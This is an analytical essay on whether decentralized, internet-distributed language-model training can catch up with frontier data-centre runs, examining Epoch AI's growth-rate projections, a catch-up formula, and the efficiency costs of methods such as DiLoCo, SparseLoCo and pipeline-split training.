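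Training runs also have an absolute limit of about 2e31 FLOP. A run of that size would train a model of about 400 trillion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. With batches of 4 million tokens, it would need 2 billion updates, or one every 4 milliseconds. Each update requires 480 sequential exchanges between chips, which take 9 microseconds each and so fill the whole 4 milliseconds.

If training compute grew four- to fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach 2e28 between late 2027 and early 2028. But Epoch AI presents this figure as the point where efficiency starts to fall, and developers could go further by accepting some waste or training for longer than three months. If they can also use much larger batches, as one scaling study suggests, the efficient range extends to about 3e30. Even if frontier runs stopped growing at 2e28, they would be 40,000 times the size of Covenant-72B,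 so this limit does little to help anyone catch up in the next few years.

Limits on money, chips and electricity are more likely to cause a real slowdown. In the middle scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), investment in the largest cluster grows about threefold a year until it reaches $200 billion in 2030, then by only 20% a year because power and chips run short. In its conservative scenario, investment levels off at $30 billion. Nesov expects growth to slow sooner, with runs of 2e28 FLOP in 2028 and 2.2e29 in 2031. That is nearly fourfold growth a year from 2026 to 2028 and about 2.2-fold a year after that. From 2026 to 2031, the largest run would grow about 170-fold, far less than the 1,000-fold growth if the fourfold trend continued. The later part of his projection depends on guesses about chips that Nvidia has not yet built.

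### The largest run and the best model

More training compute doesn't always produce a better model. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, including coding, though Epoch AI thinks it probably took less compute to train. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for the later stages. Then they found ways to train models to reason at length, mostly with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute tenfold for the same performance. Applying them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments than OpenAI could manage while competitors were ahead in coding, so it applied them to a smaller model.

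Like GPT-5, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, so training compute for the most capable models grew less than 1.6-fold a year. The models trained with the most compute were often not the most capable. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. An internet-distributed project could therefore have matched the best models of 2025 with less compute than the largest training runs used, provided it knew the same training methods.

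Epoch AI expected the two frontiers to converge again, with GPT-6 using more compute than GPT-4.5. No published estimate settles this, but OpenAI has released figures on how well its models predict text after pretraining alone. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets them as showing that pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5, and then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. This is consistent with a return to larger pretraining runs, but better data and algorithms also improve these scores. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the pattern is due to how OpenAI measured the scores.

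Reinforcement learning makes the record harder to define. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on this stage for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months, so the pace can't last long.

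Outsiders estimate the compute used after pretraining poorly. Epoch AI's database records it in a separate column. Its staff do not use test scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models, because the usual relation between the two may not hold, so its list of models above 1e25 FLOP has no compute figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chip-hours are also a poor basis for estimates, since chips do fewer FLOP per hour when generating text than in pretraining. If reinforcement learning used as much compute as pretraining and an estimate left it out, the true total would be twice the estimate, which is a smaller error than the threefold margin on Epoch AI's most confident figures. An estimate could omit more when a company uses one model to write training text for another, because there is no agreed rule on whether the first model's training compute should count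 towards the second's.

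## Growth rates and the projected catch-up date

In December 2025, Epoch AI projected that internet-distributed training runs would match frontier runs in five and a half years, around the middle of 2031, if both kept growing at their recent rates. Its researchers reviewed more than 100 papers on decentralized training and found that the largest projects had grown 600,000-fold in training compute since 2020, which they put at about 20-fold a year. Frontier runs were about 1,000 times larger but growing only about fivefold a year.

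Epoch AI did not offer the catch-up date as a prediction, and concluded that internet-distributed projects are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computing power this decade. It added that the methods used to cope with slow connections would produce a worse model even in a run of equal size. The calculation is still useful because it shows how much the date depends on each premise. The date depends most on the 20-fold growth rate, which is also the premise with the weakest support.

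### The formula

Suppose the largest frontier run uses F FLOP and the record grows by a factor f each year, while the largest internet-distributed run uses D FLOP and that record grows by a factor d. After t years the two records are F × fᵗ and D × dᵗ. They are equal when

(d ÷ f)ᵗ = F ÷ D.

The right-hand side is the gap. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

years to catch up = ln(gap) ÷ ln(d ÷ f).

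If internet-distributed training grows 20-fold a year and frontier training grows fivefold, the gap shrinks to a quarter of its size every year. It goes from 1,000 to 250, then to about 62, 16 and 4, and reaches 1 in the fifth year. The table gives the result for other growth factors.

| Yearly growth of internet-distributed runs | Yearly growth of frontier runs | Gap divided each year by | Years to close a gap of 1,000 |
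|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 5 | 4 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 6 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| 14 | 5 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | Never |

(The rows with 4 and 6 for the frontier are the ends of Epoch AI's 90% range for language models since 2020.)

With Epoch AI's rounded figures, the formula gives 5.0 years rather than five and a half. A gap that narrows fourfold each year would take five and a half years to close if it started at about 2,000 times (4^5.5). The difference probably comes from rounding. Epoch AI puts the largest internet-distributed runs at 6e22 to 6e23 FLOP, and Grok 4's training compute is about 800 times the top of that range and 8,000 times the bottom. If Consilience used 2.9e23 FLOP, as its listed token count implies, the gap at the time was about 1,700 times and the formula gives 5.4 years.

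The catch-up date is much less sensitive to errors in the gap than to errors in the growth rates. If internet-distributed runs grow 20-fold a year and frontier runs grow fivefold, an error of a factor of 3 in Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 would put the gap between 350 and 3,100 and the wait between 4.2 and 5.8 years. Nesov's larger estimate for the frontier in 2026 makes the gap 2,700 and the wait 5.7 years. Halving the growth of internet-distributed runs to tenfold doubles the wait, and halving it again means they never catch up.

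Epoch AI's prediction of "not this decade" is therefore consistent with its extrapolation, but only narrowly. Internet-distributed runs would have to grow 28-fold a year to close a 1,000-fold gap by the end of 2029, if frontier runs grow fivefold a year.

If frontier runs grow fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, they would use about 1.6e30 FLOP when internet-distributed runs caught up five years later. That is about 80 times the size at which Epoch AI expects three-month runs in data centres to become inefficient, and more than 3 million times the size of Covenant-72B. If frontier growth slows before then, the two would meet sooner and at a smaller size. Nesov projects that frontier runs will grow nearly fourfold a year until 2028 and about 2.2-fold a year after that. At those rates, internet-distributed runs growing 20-fold a year would close a 2,700-fold gap in about four years. But Nesov's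 slowdown comes from limits on money and hardware, which would probably slow the growth of internet-distributed runs too.

### Where the 20-fold rate comes from

The projects at the start of Epoch AI's trend, in 2020, used between 1e17 and 1e18 FLOP, an estimate obtained by dividing the 2025 records by 600,000. A single H100 at 40% utilization could do that much computation in 4 to 42 minutes. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, used at least 300,000 times as much. The early projects tested whether training over slow connections worked at all, which did not require a large model.

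A researcher can scale up 20-fold from such a base by renting a few more machines or leaving them on overnight. Scaling up 20-fold from Covenant-72B would mean keeping about 340 nodes of eight B200s each, instead of 17, working together for 80 days, or running the original 17 for more than four years.

Frontier runs also grew faster while they were small. Epoch AI tentatively explained this by suggesting that scaling up cost little below about 1e22 FLOP, a size that internet-distributed training passed in 2024 with INTELLECT-1. If that explanation is right and also applies to internet-distributed training, the 20-fold figure is a poor guide to growth after INTELLECT-1.

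Epoch AI's growth figures also seem inconsistent. At 20-fold a year, 600,000-fold growth takes only 4.4 years, but Epoch AI published its figures at the end of 2025, at least five years after the first projects in the trend. A 600,000-fold increase is about 14-fold a year over five years, or about 9-fold a year over six. The 20-fold figure may be the slope of a line fitted through many runs, or the count may stop at INTELLECT-1 in late 2024, about 4.4 years after the middle of 2020. Either would be a reasonable way to measure growth. But 14-fold growth puts the catch-up date more than a year and a half later than 20-fold growth does, and 9-fold growth puts it almost seven years later, so the choice of growth rate affects the date more than any doubt about the size of Grok 4.

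### Growth since INTELLECT-1

Recent records are a more direct test. INTELLECT-1 finished in November 2024 with 6.0e22 FLOP, and Lidin and colleagues reported Covenant-72B in March 2026 with 4.8e23. The record rose about eightfold in 16 months, or 4.8-fold a year. This rate is calculated only from the sizes and dates of the two runs and is not Epoch AI's.

Internet-distributed runs were growing 4.8-fold a year, about as fast as frontier runs. At that rate, they would never catch up if frontier runs grew fivefold a year, and would take about 38 years if frontier runs grew fourfold. If the record had kept growing 20-fold a year after INTELLECT-1, it would have reached about 3.3e24 FLOP by March 2026, seven times the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

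Each month without a new record lowers the average growth rate of internet-distributed training. Pluralis-8B, which stopped training in June 2026, was far smaller than Covenant-72B. If no run larger than Covenant-72B appears by the end of 2026, growth since INTELLECT-1 will have averaged 2.7-fold a year, and the gap with frontier runs will have widened over that period.

Two runs can't establish a growth rate, however. If Covenant-72B finished training two months before the paper came out, the rate from INTELLECT-1 was 5.9-fold a year. If its organisers had found twice as many participants and trained it on twice as much text, the rate would have been 7.9-fold. The record is also slightly uncertain. The top of Epoch AI's range, 6e23 FLOP, presumably refers to Consilience. If so, Consilience used more compute than Covenant-72B, and the record rose tenfold by the end of 2025 and has not risen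 since, which would make the average about threefold a year by the end of 2026. All these rates are well below 20-fold a year, but none shows whether the slowdown will last.

The slowdown did not show up in parameter counts. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had forecast the first distributed run with 30 billion parameters by April 2025. When INTELLECT-2 arrived that month, Clark (2025) counted the forecast as confirmed and predicted a run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December. That prediction was also about right, since Covenant AI was already training its 72-billion-parameter model when Epoch AI published its article at the end of the year.

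But INTELLECT-2 only added reinforcement learning to an existing model, and Covenant-72B had 7.2 times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1 but only 1.1 times as many training tokens. Training compute depends on both. If the tokens had grown in proportion to the parameters, the run would have used about 3.1e24 FLOP, almost exactly what the 20-fold trend required, but the same nodes would have needed well over a year. There was no strong reason to keep the proportion, because INTELLECT-1 used an unusually large amount of text for its size, about 100 tokens per parameter against Covenant-72B's 15. Still, the software could train a much larger model before anyone had gathered the computing power to train it on proportionally more text.

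### Whether one run could restore the trend

The best objection to these figures is that records come in jumps. A project may spend a year on its software and then produce a model many times larger than anything before it. *INTELLECT-1* was one such jump. Prime Intellect called it a tenfold scale-up from its previous research in an announcement shared on the Effective Altruism Forum as *INTELLECT-1 Release*. Measured growth is therefore low just before a jump and high just after it. Fitting a trend over several years smooths this out, which is an advantage of Epoch AI's method over comparing two runs.

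A single donor can cause a jump in training compute. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an open project that is training a mixture-of-experts model on compute donated by the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation. The project plans to train the model, which has 23 billion active parameters, on 18 trillion tokens by 1 December 2026. By the usual formula, that would take 2.5e24 FLOP, about five times as much as Covenant-72B. This suggests roughly how much compute one donation can provide, whatever network connects the chips.

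If an internet-distributed project received a similar gift and finished a run of that size by the end of 2026, the record would have grown 5.9-fold a year since INTELLECT-1, slightly faster than the frontier. That would reverse the recent widening of the gap, leaving Grok 4's run about 200 times larger than the record. Closing the remaining gap at that pace would still take about 14 years if frontier runs grew fourfold a year and more than 30 if they grew fivefold. For the five-year projection to hold, the record would have to return to the 20-fold trend by the end of 2026, which would need a run of about 3.3e25 FLOP. That is 13 times the size of the Marin run and nearly as large as Meta's run for Llama 3, so it would take a budget like Meta's.

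Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, was roughly 4,000 times slower than a frontier data centre, judged by the computation that went into the model. Epoch AI put its speed at 9e17 FLOP/s, which is only about 300 times slower. That figure would make a much larger run look close, because 100 days at that speed would come to 7.8e24 FLOP, 16 times what Covenant-72B used. But at that speed the network would have finished Covenant-72B in six days, and the run probably took about 80, at an average of 7e16 FLOP/s. Epoch AI may have counted the top speed of the chips, or machines whose work never reached the model.

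A return to 20-fold annual growth would also have to last five years for internet-distributed runs to catch up. Epoch AI compares today's networks with the largest volunteer project and with Bitcoin, and concludes that these runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their present size. It says the current growth could therefore continue for three to six years. But at 20-fold a year, runs would grow 50-fold in 1.3 years and 5,000-fold in 2.8. Three to six years fits growth of about fourfold a year, which is the rate at which the gap with frontier runs would narrow. If Epoch AI used that rate by mistake, then on its own estimates the trend would reach even the upper limit in less than three years.

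Chip supply supports the same conclusion. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training compute grows 20-fold a year and runs stay the same length, each year's run needs eight times the previous year's share of new chips, or about 33,000 times the original share after five years. For frontier runs, whose compute grows fivefold a year, the share only doubles each year.

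### How others have read the projection

Clark (2026) brought the projection to many readers in his newsletter, *Import AI 439*. He asked whether a decentralized run could ever rival the compute of a frontier run and answered "Probably not." Epoch AI ruled this out only for this decade, and Clark gave no separate argument for going further. He also repeated the growth rates of 20-fold and fivefold, and called the difference between them the most important thing in the study.

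Clark thinks the trend matters even if distributed training never catches up with frontier training. In his account, about five companies can currently afford to train a competitive model, and universities, governments and independent groups train nothing at the frontier. Pooling compute would give these groups a way to take part, and the effects on who controls AI would grow as the gap narrowed. Clark's own company is among the five or so, which means he is describing a possible challenge to its position.

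Clark was, if anything, more cautious after Covenant-72B. In *ImportAI 449*, he compared its roughly 160 chips with the tens to hundreds of thousands used for frontier models. He wrote that people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024, but that it was "a long way from the frontier". He could imagine models from distributed training running on people's own devices while large proprietary models dominated the cloud. That future doesn't require distributed training to catch up, because a model small enough for a phone needs much less training compute than the largest model of its day.

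Cryptocurrency sites were more enthusiastic and left out Clark's caveat. BlockEden, an industry blog, credited him in March 2026 with noting that decentralized training was growing "four times faster" than frontier training. The growth figures are Epoch AI's, and "four times faster" misdescribes them. Decentralized runs grow 20-fold a year, doubling in size every 2.8 months, while frontier runs grow fivefold, doubling every 5.2 months, so by that measure decentralized training is growing less than twice as fast. The gap between them shrinks by a factor of four each year. TAO Daily's *Anthropic Co-Founder Highlights Covenant AI as Largest Decentralized Training Network* (2026) treated the newsletter as recognition from inside the leading companies. The site serves the community around Bittensor, the blockchain on which Covenant-72B was trained, so its readers had an interest in the good news.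 This finding was also Epoch AI's. Its researchers wrote that Templar was the largest active network they had found, but that it was still some 300 times slower than a frontier data centre by their own generous count.

Governance researchers had been less willing to name a date. *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, written some months before Epoch AI's study, left open whether low-communication training could keep up with the frontier. It reported that start-ups in the field aimed to train models at the level of OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025. No internet-distributed run on record came near that level.

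According to the same paper, the largest cloud companies will probably stay ahead because they can quickly adopt any decentralized training technique that proves useful to them. This complicates any projection of this kind. The formula treats the two growth factors as independent, but a better way of training across slow connections may also help a company combine several of its own data centres. If so, some of what speeds up the smaller runs will also speed up the larger ones.

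Epoch AI is more hopeful, expecting better algorithms and more efficient hardware to keep internet-distributed runs from trailing very far behind. Those improvements do make a model of any given quality cheaper to train, so pooled projects will be able to build models that only large companies could afford a few years earlier. But the companies get the same improvements, usually first. Covenant-72B used only slightly more training compute than GPT-3, which OpenAI had released almost six years earlier.

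## What slow connections cost as runs grow

The catch-up formula treats a FLOP in an internet-distributed run as equal to a FLOP in a data centre. But slow connections leave chips waiting for data, so they complete less computation in a month, and the methods that shorten the wait tend to produce a slightly worse model from the same amount of computation. Totals such as Covenant-72B's 4.8e23 FLOP count only completed work, so they already reflect the lost time but not the lost quality. To account for the lost quality, a run's effective compute is defined as the compute a single data centre would need to produce an equally good model.

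### Exchanging updates less often

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B both used versions of DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a training method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe how a round works:

1. All nodes start with identical copies of the model.
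2. Each node trains its copy alone, on its own share of the text, for a set number of ordinary training steps, called inner steps.
3. Each node subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with.
4. The nodes average these differences over the network.
5. The software treats the average as if it were a gradient and makes one adjustment to the starting model, called the outer step. This includes momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier rounds. Every node then copies the result.

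INTELLECT-1 took 100 inner steps per round and sent each number in 8 bits instead of 32, so it needed 400 times less traffic than ordinary data-parallel training. In each round it computed for about 38 minutes and synchronised for about 8.3 minutes, according to Lidin and colleagues (Epoch AI gives 7). Without either technique, the chips would have computed for only 23 seconds before each exchange of about 33 minutes, and so stood idle 99% of the time.

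The drawback is that the copies drift apart during the inner steps. In the original DiLoCo experiments, 500 inner steps per round reduced performance only slightly, as Epoch AI notes. Charles and colleagues found that the model's error grew with the number of inner steps, but grew less for larger models, which is encouraging for bigger runs.

### Sending a small part of each update

Covenant-72B used SparseLoCo, a version of DiLoCo that compresses the differences before nodes send them. It divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096. In each block, a node sends only the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position (12 bits can label 2¹² = 4,096 positions). The saving works out as follows:

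- Uncompressed block: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits
- Compressed block: 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits
- Ratio: 131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146

Covenant-72B's update therefore shrank from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Most of the remaining data records the positions of the values that are sent. In theory, each position needs only 7.36 bits, but Lidin and colleagues found that codes close to this limit took too much extra work.

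If a node discarded the other 98% of its changes, the model would lose many small but consistent ones. SparseLoCo prevents this with error feedback, in which the node stores whatever it did not send, shrinks it by 5% and adds it to the next round's changes. If a parameter moves slightly in the same direction every round, its stored change grows until it is among the 64 largest in its block and the node sends it.

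Each node uploads its update to cloud storage, then downloads all the accepted updates and averages them itself. With 20 nodes, each one uploads 2 gigabytes and downloads about 37. Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds per round on average, with connections limited to 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. These figures are inconsistent, because at those speeds the upload would take 2.4 minutes and the downloads another 10, and the chips would compute only 62% of the time. The 70 seconds would make sense if the limits were in megabytes per second, which is eight times faster. Either way, the nodes probably had much faster connections than the stated limits.

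The downloads also grow with the number of nodes. With 10,000 nodes, each would have to download about 20 terabytes per round, which would take 11 hours even at 500 megabytes per second. A server could average the updates and send out a single result, but because nodes choose different parameters to send, the average of thousands of updates could include most of the model and would compress far less well. SparseLoCo has worked well with 20 nodes, but a frontier-sized run would need a different way to combine the updates.

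### Sending while computing

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that lets nodes keep training during an exchange. It divides the model into fragments and synchronises each at a different point in the round. A node sends a fragment, carries on training and merges the averaged version a few steps later. The merged fragment is slightly out of date by then, so quality suffers if the delay is too long. The recommended maximum is five steps.

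Overlapping communication with computation would have helped INTELLECT-1 much more if the model had been exchanged in fragments. Exchanging the whole model took 8.3 minutes, while five inner steps took 1.9 minutes. Overlapping the two would have hidden less than a quarter of the exchange and raised the share of time spent computing only from 82% to 86%. With 20 fragments, each exchange would have taken about 25 seconds, or roughly one step, so overlap could have hidden nearly all of the communication.

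*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that using the overlap without the fragments produced a negligible gain in computing time on slow connections. Training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model also failed, after about 900 steps with 100 inner steps per round and after about 500 steps with Streaming DiLoCo's recommended settings. The researchers concluded that dividing the model into fragments is also crucial for keeping training stable.

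### Splitting the model across machines

All these methods require each node to hold a complete copy of the model. Pluralis instead gives each machine one of the model's seven stages, so a single gaming GPU can take part. Alexander Long, a co-author of the Pluralis-8B report, had already argued for this approach in *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024), noting that one layer of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up only about 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. The best evidence at the time was a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained over 200-megabit connections at about half the normal speed.

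In Pluralis-8B, a program called a trainer relays the intermediate results from one stage to the next. After the last stage computes the error, the trainer works back through the stages to get the gradients. Avraham and colleagues compress the intermediate results about a hundredfold by restricting them to a small set of directions. Every 20 steps, machines in the same stage average a small part of their parameters in the background. Only Pluralis's own machines do the averaging, because a contributor who left halfway through would spoil part of the result.

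With this method, communication takes up a smaller share of training time for larger models, because doubling a model's width doubles the data that passes between stages but quadruples the arithmetic in each layer. But larger models also need more stages if the machines stay the same size. Pluralis-8B has about 1.2 billion parameters per stage, so a model with 405 billion would need about 330 stages. At a tenth of a second per exchange, a piece of text would take about 66 seconds to go through all of them and back, slightly longer than an entire Pluralis-8B training step. The machines can process many pieces of text at once, but nobody has tested a chain that long over the internet.

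### Reinforcement learning over slow links

Asynchronous reinforcement learning avoids most of this traffic, because contributors send back only text. According to Epoch AI, over 800 nodes generated attempts in INTELLECT-2, using four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model.

The FLOP formula doesn't readily explain this fourfold ratio. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and learning from it takes about 6, because the training machines repeat the forward pass with the latest model before they run the backward pass. The generating machines would do four times as much arithmetic only if the project threw away eleven of every twelve attempts. INTELLECT-2 did throw some away, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. But generating text also leaves chips idle while they fetch data from memory, so it takes far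 more chip time than its arithmetic suggests. The fourfold figure probably measures chip time, at least in part.

Contributors also have to download each new version of the model. INTELLECT-2's 32 billion parameters take up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, which takes about nine minutes to download at one gigabit per second. A model of DeepSeek-V3's size would take an hour and a half even at 8 bits per number. If contributors' copies of that larger model could be at most five updates old, the project could make only one update every 18 minutes. Every machine would also need enough memory to run the model, so most home computers still couldn't help train very large models.

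### How much time the runs lost

The projects measured their losses in different ways, so the last column of this table mixes two kinds of percentage.

| Run | Computing per round | Communicating per round | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 38 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 82.1% of time spent computing |
| Covenant-72B | 20 minutes | 70 seconds | 94.5% of time spent computing |
| Pluralis-8B | Continuous | In the background | 63% of the tokens per unit of computing power that a central H100 cluster achieves |

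Unlike the first two percentages, Pluralis's figure reflects how fast the chips worked while they were computing. Avraham and colleagues report 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations of pooled computing power. If they counted each chip at its top speed, the usual formula of 6 FLOP per parameter per token implies that the run used about 22% of the available speed, compared with about 34% for the central cluster. To save memory, each machine runs its forward pass again during the backward pass. This repetition makes up a quarter of the machine's arithmetic and probably explains part of the shortfall.

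A machine that joins the Pluralis-8B run also needs about eight hours, at the run's average pace, before its work counts. It takes 400 steps to catch up with the current parameters and another 100 to prepare its optimizer. Even so, the run maintained its speed through 669 arrivals and 607 departures.

These losses are small compared with the thousandfold gap with frontier runs. Without any waiting, INTELLECT-1 could have done only 22% more computation in the same 42 days.

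### The penalty for many nodes

Lost quality could matter more, because it grows with the number of nodes. In slides on MuLoCo, a newer variant, Thérien, Huang and colleagues call this "DiLoCo's biggest problem".

The best measurements come from Charles and colleagues, who trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with one, two, four and eight copies (replicas) of the model. They kept the total amount of training text fixed for each size, tuned the settings separately each time, and compared the models' loss on text not used in training.

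With one copy of the model, DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary data-parallel training at every size, because the outer step's momentum helps even without communication between copies. A data centre could get the same benefit, so the fair way to measure the efficiency lost to distribution is to compare many copies with one, as Epoch AI does. It estimates that going from one copy to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5.

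At 2.4 billion parameters, training with eight copies gave 1.5% more loss than training with one. With one copy, loss is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.096, so a single copy would reach that higher loss with a model about 14% smaller. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which makes compute proportional to the square of model size. Eight copies therefore used 1.35 times the compute that one copy would need for the same loss. The table converts loss into compute in the same way for other sizes.

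| Parameters | Extra loss with eight copies instead of one | Equivalent factor in compute | The same rate extended to 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 4.0% | 2.3 | 37 |
| 180 million | 2.6% | 1.7 | 10 |
| 550 million | 2.0% | 1.5 | 6 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.7% | 1.4 | 5 |
| 2.4 billion | 1.5% | 1.35 | 4 |

(The last column assumes that each eightfold increase in copies costs the same factor again. Going from 1 to 10,000 takes 4.43 such increases.)

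Epoch AI estimates that the penalty for 10,000 nodes is a factor of 6, though it calls this estimate naive. The figure is 1.5 raised to the power of 4.43, and it matches the result for a model with 550 million parameters. The penalty shrinks as models grow, so 6 could be too high for a large model.

But the estimated factor of 4 at 10,000 copies could be too low, because it assumes that every increase in copies carries the same penalty factor. At 2.4 billion parameters, going from four copies to eight raised the loss by 0.8%, more than the 0.65% increase from going from one to four. If every later doubling carried the same penalty as the one from four to eight, the factor would be about 8.

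It is also unclear whether the penalty keeps shrinking in larger models. Charles and colleagues used at most four copies when they trained models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. Compared with one copy, four copies had 0.65% more loss at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.50% at 4 billion and 0.48% at 10 billion, so the improvement had nearly stopped. The formulas they fitted to the smaller models implied that four copies would match ordinary data-parallel training at around 4 billion parameters and then overtake it, but at 10 billion four copies still had 0.29% more loss than data-parallel training. Poorly chosen settings might explain this, since the researchers predicted the settings for the two largest models instead of tuning them.

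The experiments are therefore weak evidence about frontier-sized runs. A run as large as Grok 4's, at Covenant-72B's speed per node and over the same 80 days, would need about 17,600 nodes. If each node trained its own copy, there would be 2,200 times as many copies as in the largest experiment, and the model would be perhaps a hundred times larger. But several servers can share a copy. If the same hardware were in 100 sites with fast internal networks, each site could train one copy, and the penalty would be about 2.5 by Epoch AI's rule. Each site would then have about 1,400 B200 chips, which would make this a network of medium-sized data centres.

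One likely cause of the penalty is that the copies learn different things. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, found that updates from different copies point in almost unrelated directions. The average of M such updates is only about 1/√M as long as each one, or about a third as long with 8 copies and a hundredth with 10,000. A larger outer step can compensate for the shorter length, and Charles and colleagues found that more copies needed larger outer steps. The Google team instead averages the lengths and directions separately. This made little difference with 8 copies but greatly improved results with 16, so better averaging may remove some of the penalty.

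Adding nodes also leaves each one with less work per step. In Charles and colleagues' experiments, the best total batch size grew roughly with the cube root of the number of copies. By that rule, 10,000 copies would need a batch only 23 times as large as a single copy's, so each node would process about 1/440 as much text per step. The nodes would then have to either exchange updates much more often or use a larger batch than is best and accept a worse model.

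For Covenant-72B, with 17 copies on average, Epoch AI's rule gives a penalty of about 1.7, which reduces effective compute from 4.8e23 to 2.8e23 FLOP. This is only a rough illustration, because the rule comes from plain DiLoCo, and Lidin and colleagues report that SparseLoCo does better. The model's test scores can't show how large the penalty was, because its training data differed from that of the models in the comparison. Epoch AI's evidence that the losses are modest has a similar weakness, because it relies on a single comparison with a model specialised in programming. On Epoch AI's index of overall capability, INTELLECT-1 scores about the same as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which is from the same period and used similar training compute.

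A sixfold penalty would delay the catch-up date by 1.3 years if internet-distributed runs grew 20-fold a year and frontier runs grew fivefold. The delay would be 4.6 years if internet-distributed runs grew 5.9-fold a year and frontier runs grew fourfold.

### Unequal and failing machines

Ordinary DiLoCo waits for every node at the end of a round, so one slow machine delays all the others. Decoupled DiLoCo removes this wait. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model without stopping, while a central program collects fragments of the model from whichever groups are ready, averages them and sends back the result. Groups that have processed more text count for more in the average.

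The team tested this on eight groups of Google chips of two types, with the slowest group 18% behind the fastest and some extra random delays. When the program waited for all eight groups, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. When it went ahead as soon as one group was ready, the chips never stopped, but the model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. The score rose back to 37.0 when the software added a short wait, calculated to keep every chip working, that let more groups take part in each average.

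The team also simulated failures on the scale of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, or one failure roughly every 26 seconds. Chips split into eight separate groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for data-parallel training that could drop and re-add machines. The resulting 5-billion-parameter models averaged 69.8 and 69.7 on text tests.

This is good evidence that unreliable machines need not damage a model. But the groups communicated over Google's own data-centre network, the real experiments used only thousands of chips, and no model had more than 9 billion parameters. The tests are also too imprecise to detect a small loss of quality. After further training, for example, one DiLoCo model scored 35.4 on grade-school mathematics against 23.8 for the data-parallel model, but 18.6 against 21.4 on a harder knowledge test.

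Results from the public internet are consistent with Google's but come from smaller models. In experiments on models with about 1 billion parameters, Avraham and colleagues found that training coped when some machines were up to ten times faster than others. Quality fell when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging, and recovered once the software removed the failing machines.

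### Whether known methods leave enough room

Epoch AI expects that slow connections won't limit internet-distributed runs any time soon. Its argument starts from INTELLECT-1, which used only DiLoCo and 8-bit numbers. Sending 4-bit numbers, and only a quarter of them, would make the messages eight times smaller, so the same connections could handle a model eight times larger. If the training text grew in proportion, the run would use 64 times as much compute. Streaming DiLoCo could then double the model's size, which would quadruple compute and bring the total increase to 256-fold, or about 1.5e25 FLOP.

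Covenant-72B has already achieved more compression than Epoch AI's example requires. The example allows one bit per parameter per round, not counting the positions of the values. Covenant-72B sent 0.22 bits, including positions, compared with 8 for INTELLECT-1. How well such compression works depends on the method, though. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found 4-bit updates as good as 16-bit ones but 2-bit updates unacceptable, while SparseLoCo uses 2-bit values and carries the errors over to later rounds.

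The factor of 64 also assumes that the project can find 64 times as much computing power. To reach that factor, a model eight times larger than INTELLECT-1 would have to match its 100 training tokens per parameter. At the more usual 20 tokens per parameter, compute would increase only about 13-fold. Covenant-72B is 7.2 times the size of INTELLECT-1 but used only 8 times as much compute.

The factor of 4 for Streaming DiLoCo has a bigger problem. Epoch AI reasons that if a model grows n-fold, each exchange takes n times as long. The cluster has to grow n²-fold to finish the run in the same time, and the batch grows by n^0.3, so the computing time per round changes by a factor of n × n^0.3 ÷ n² = n^−0.7. The exchange still fits behind the computation as long as

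7 × n ≤ 38 ÷ n^0.7,

which holds up to n = 2.7. Epoch AI cautiously rounds this down to 2, and using 8.3 minutes for the exchange instead of 7 lowers it only to 2.4.

But the calculation uses INTELLECT-1's original 38 minutes of computing per round, even though the model would already be eight times larger by this point. By the same rule, computing a round would then take only about 9 minutes, while the exchange would still take 7. Streaming DiLoCo would therefore allow a model only 1.15 times larger, which would multiply compute by 1.3 instead of 4. Total compute would increase about 84-fold, to 5e24 FLOP, or about 1% of Grok 4's training compute.

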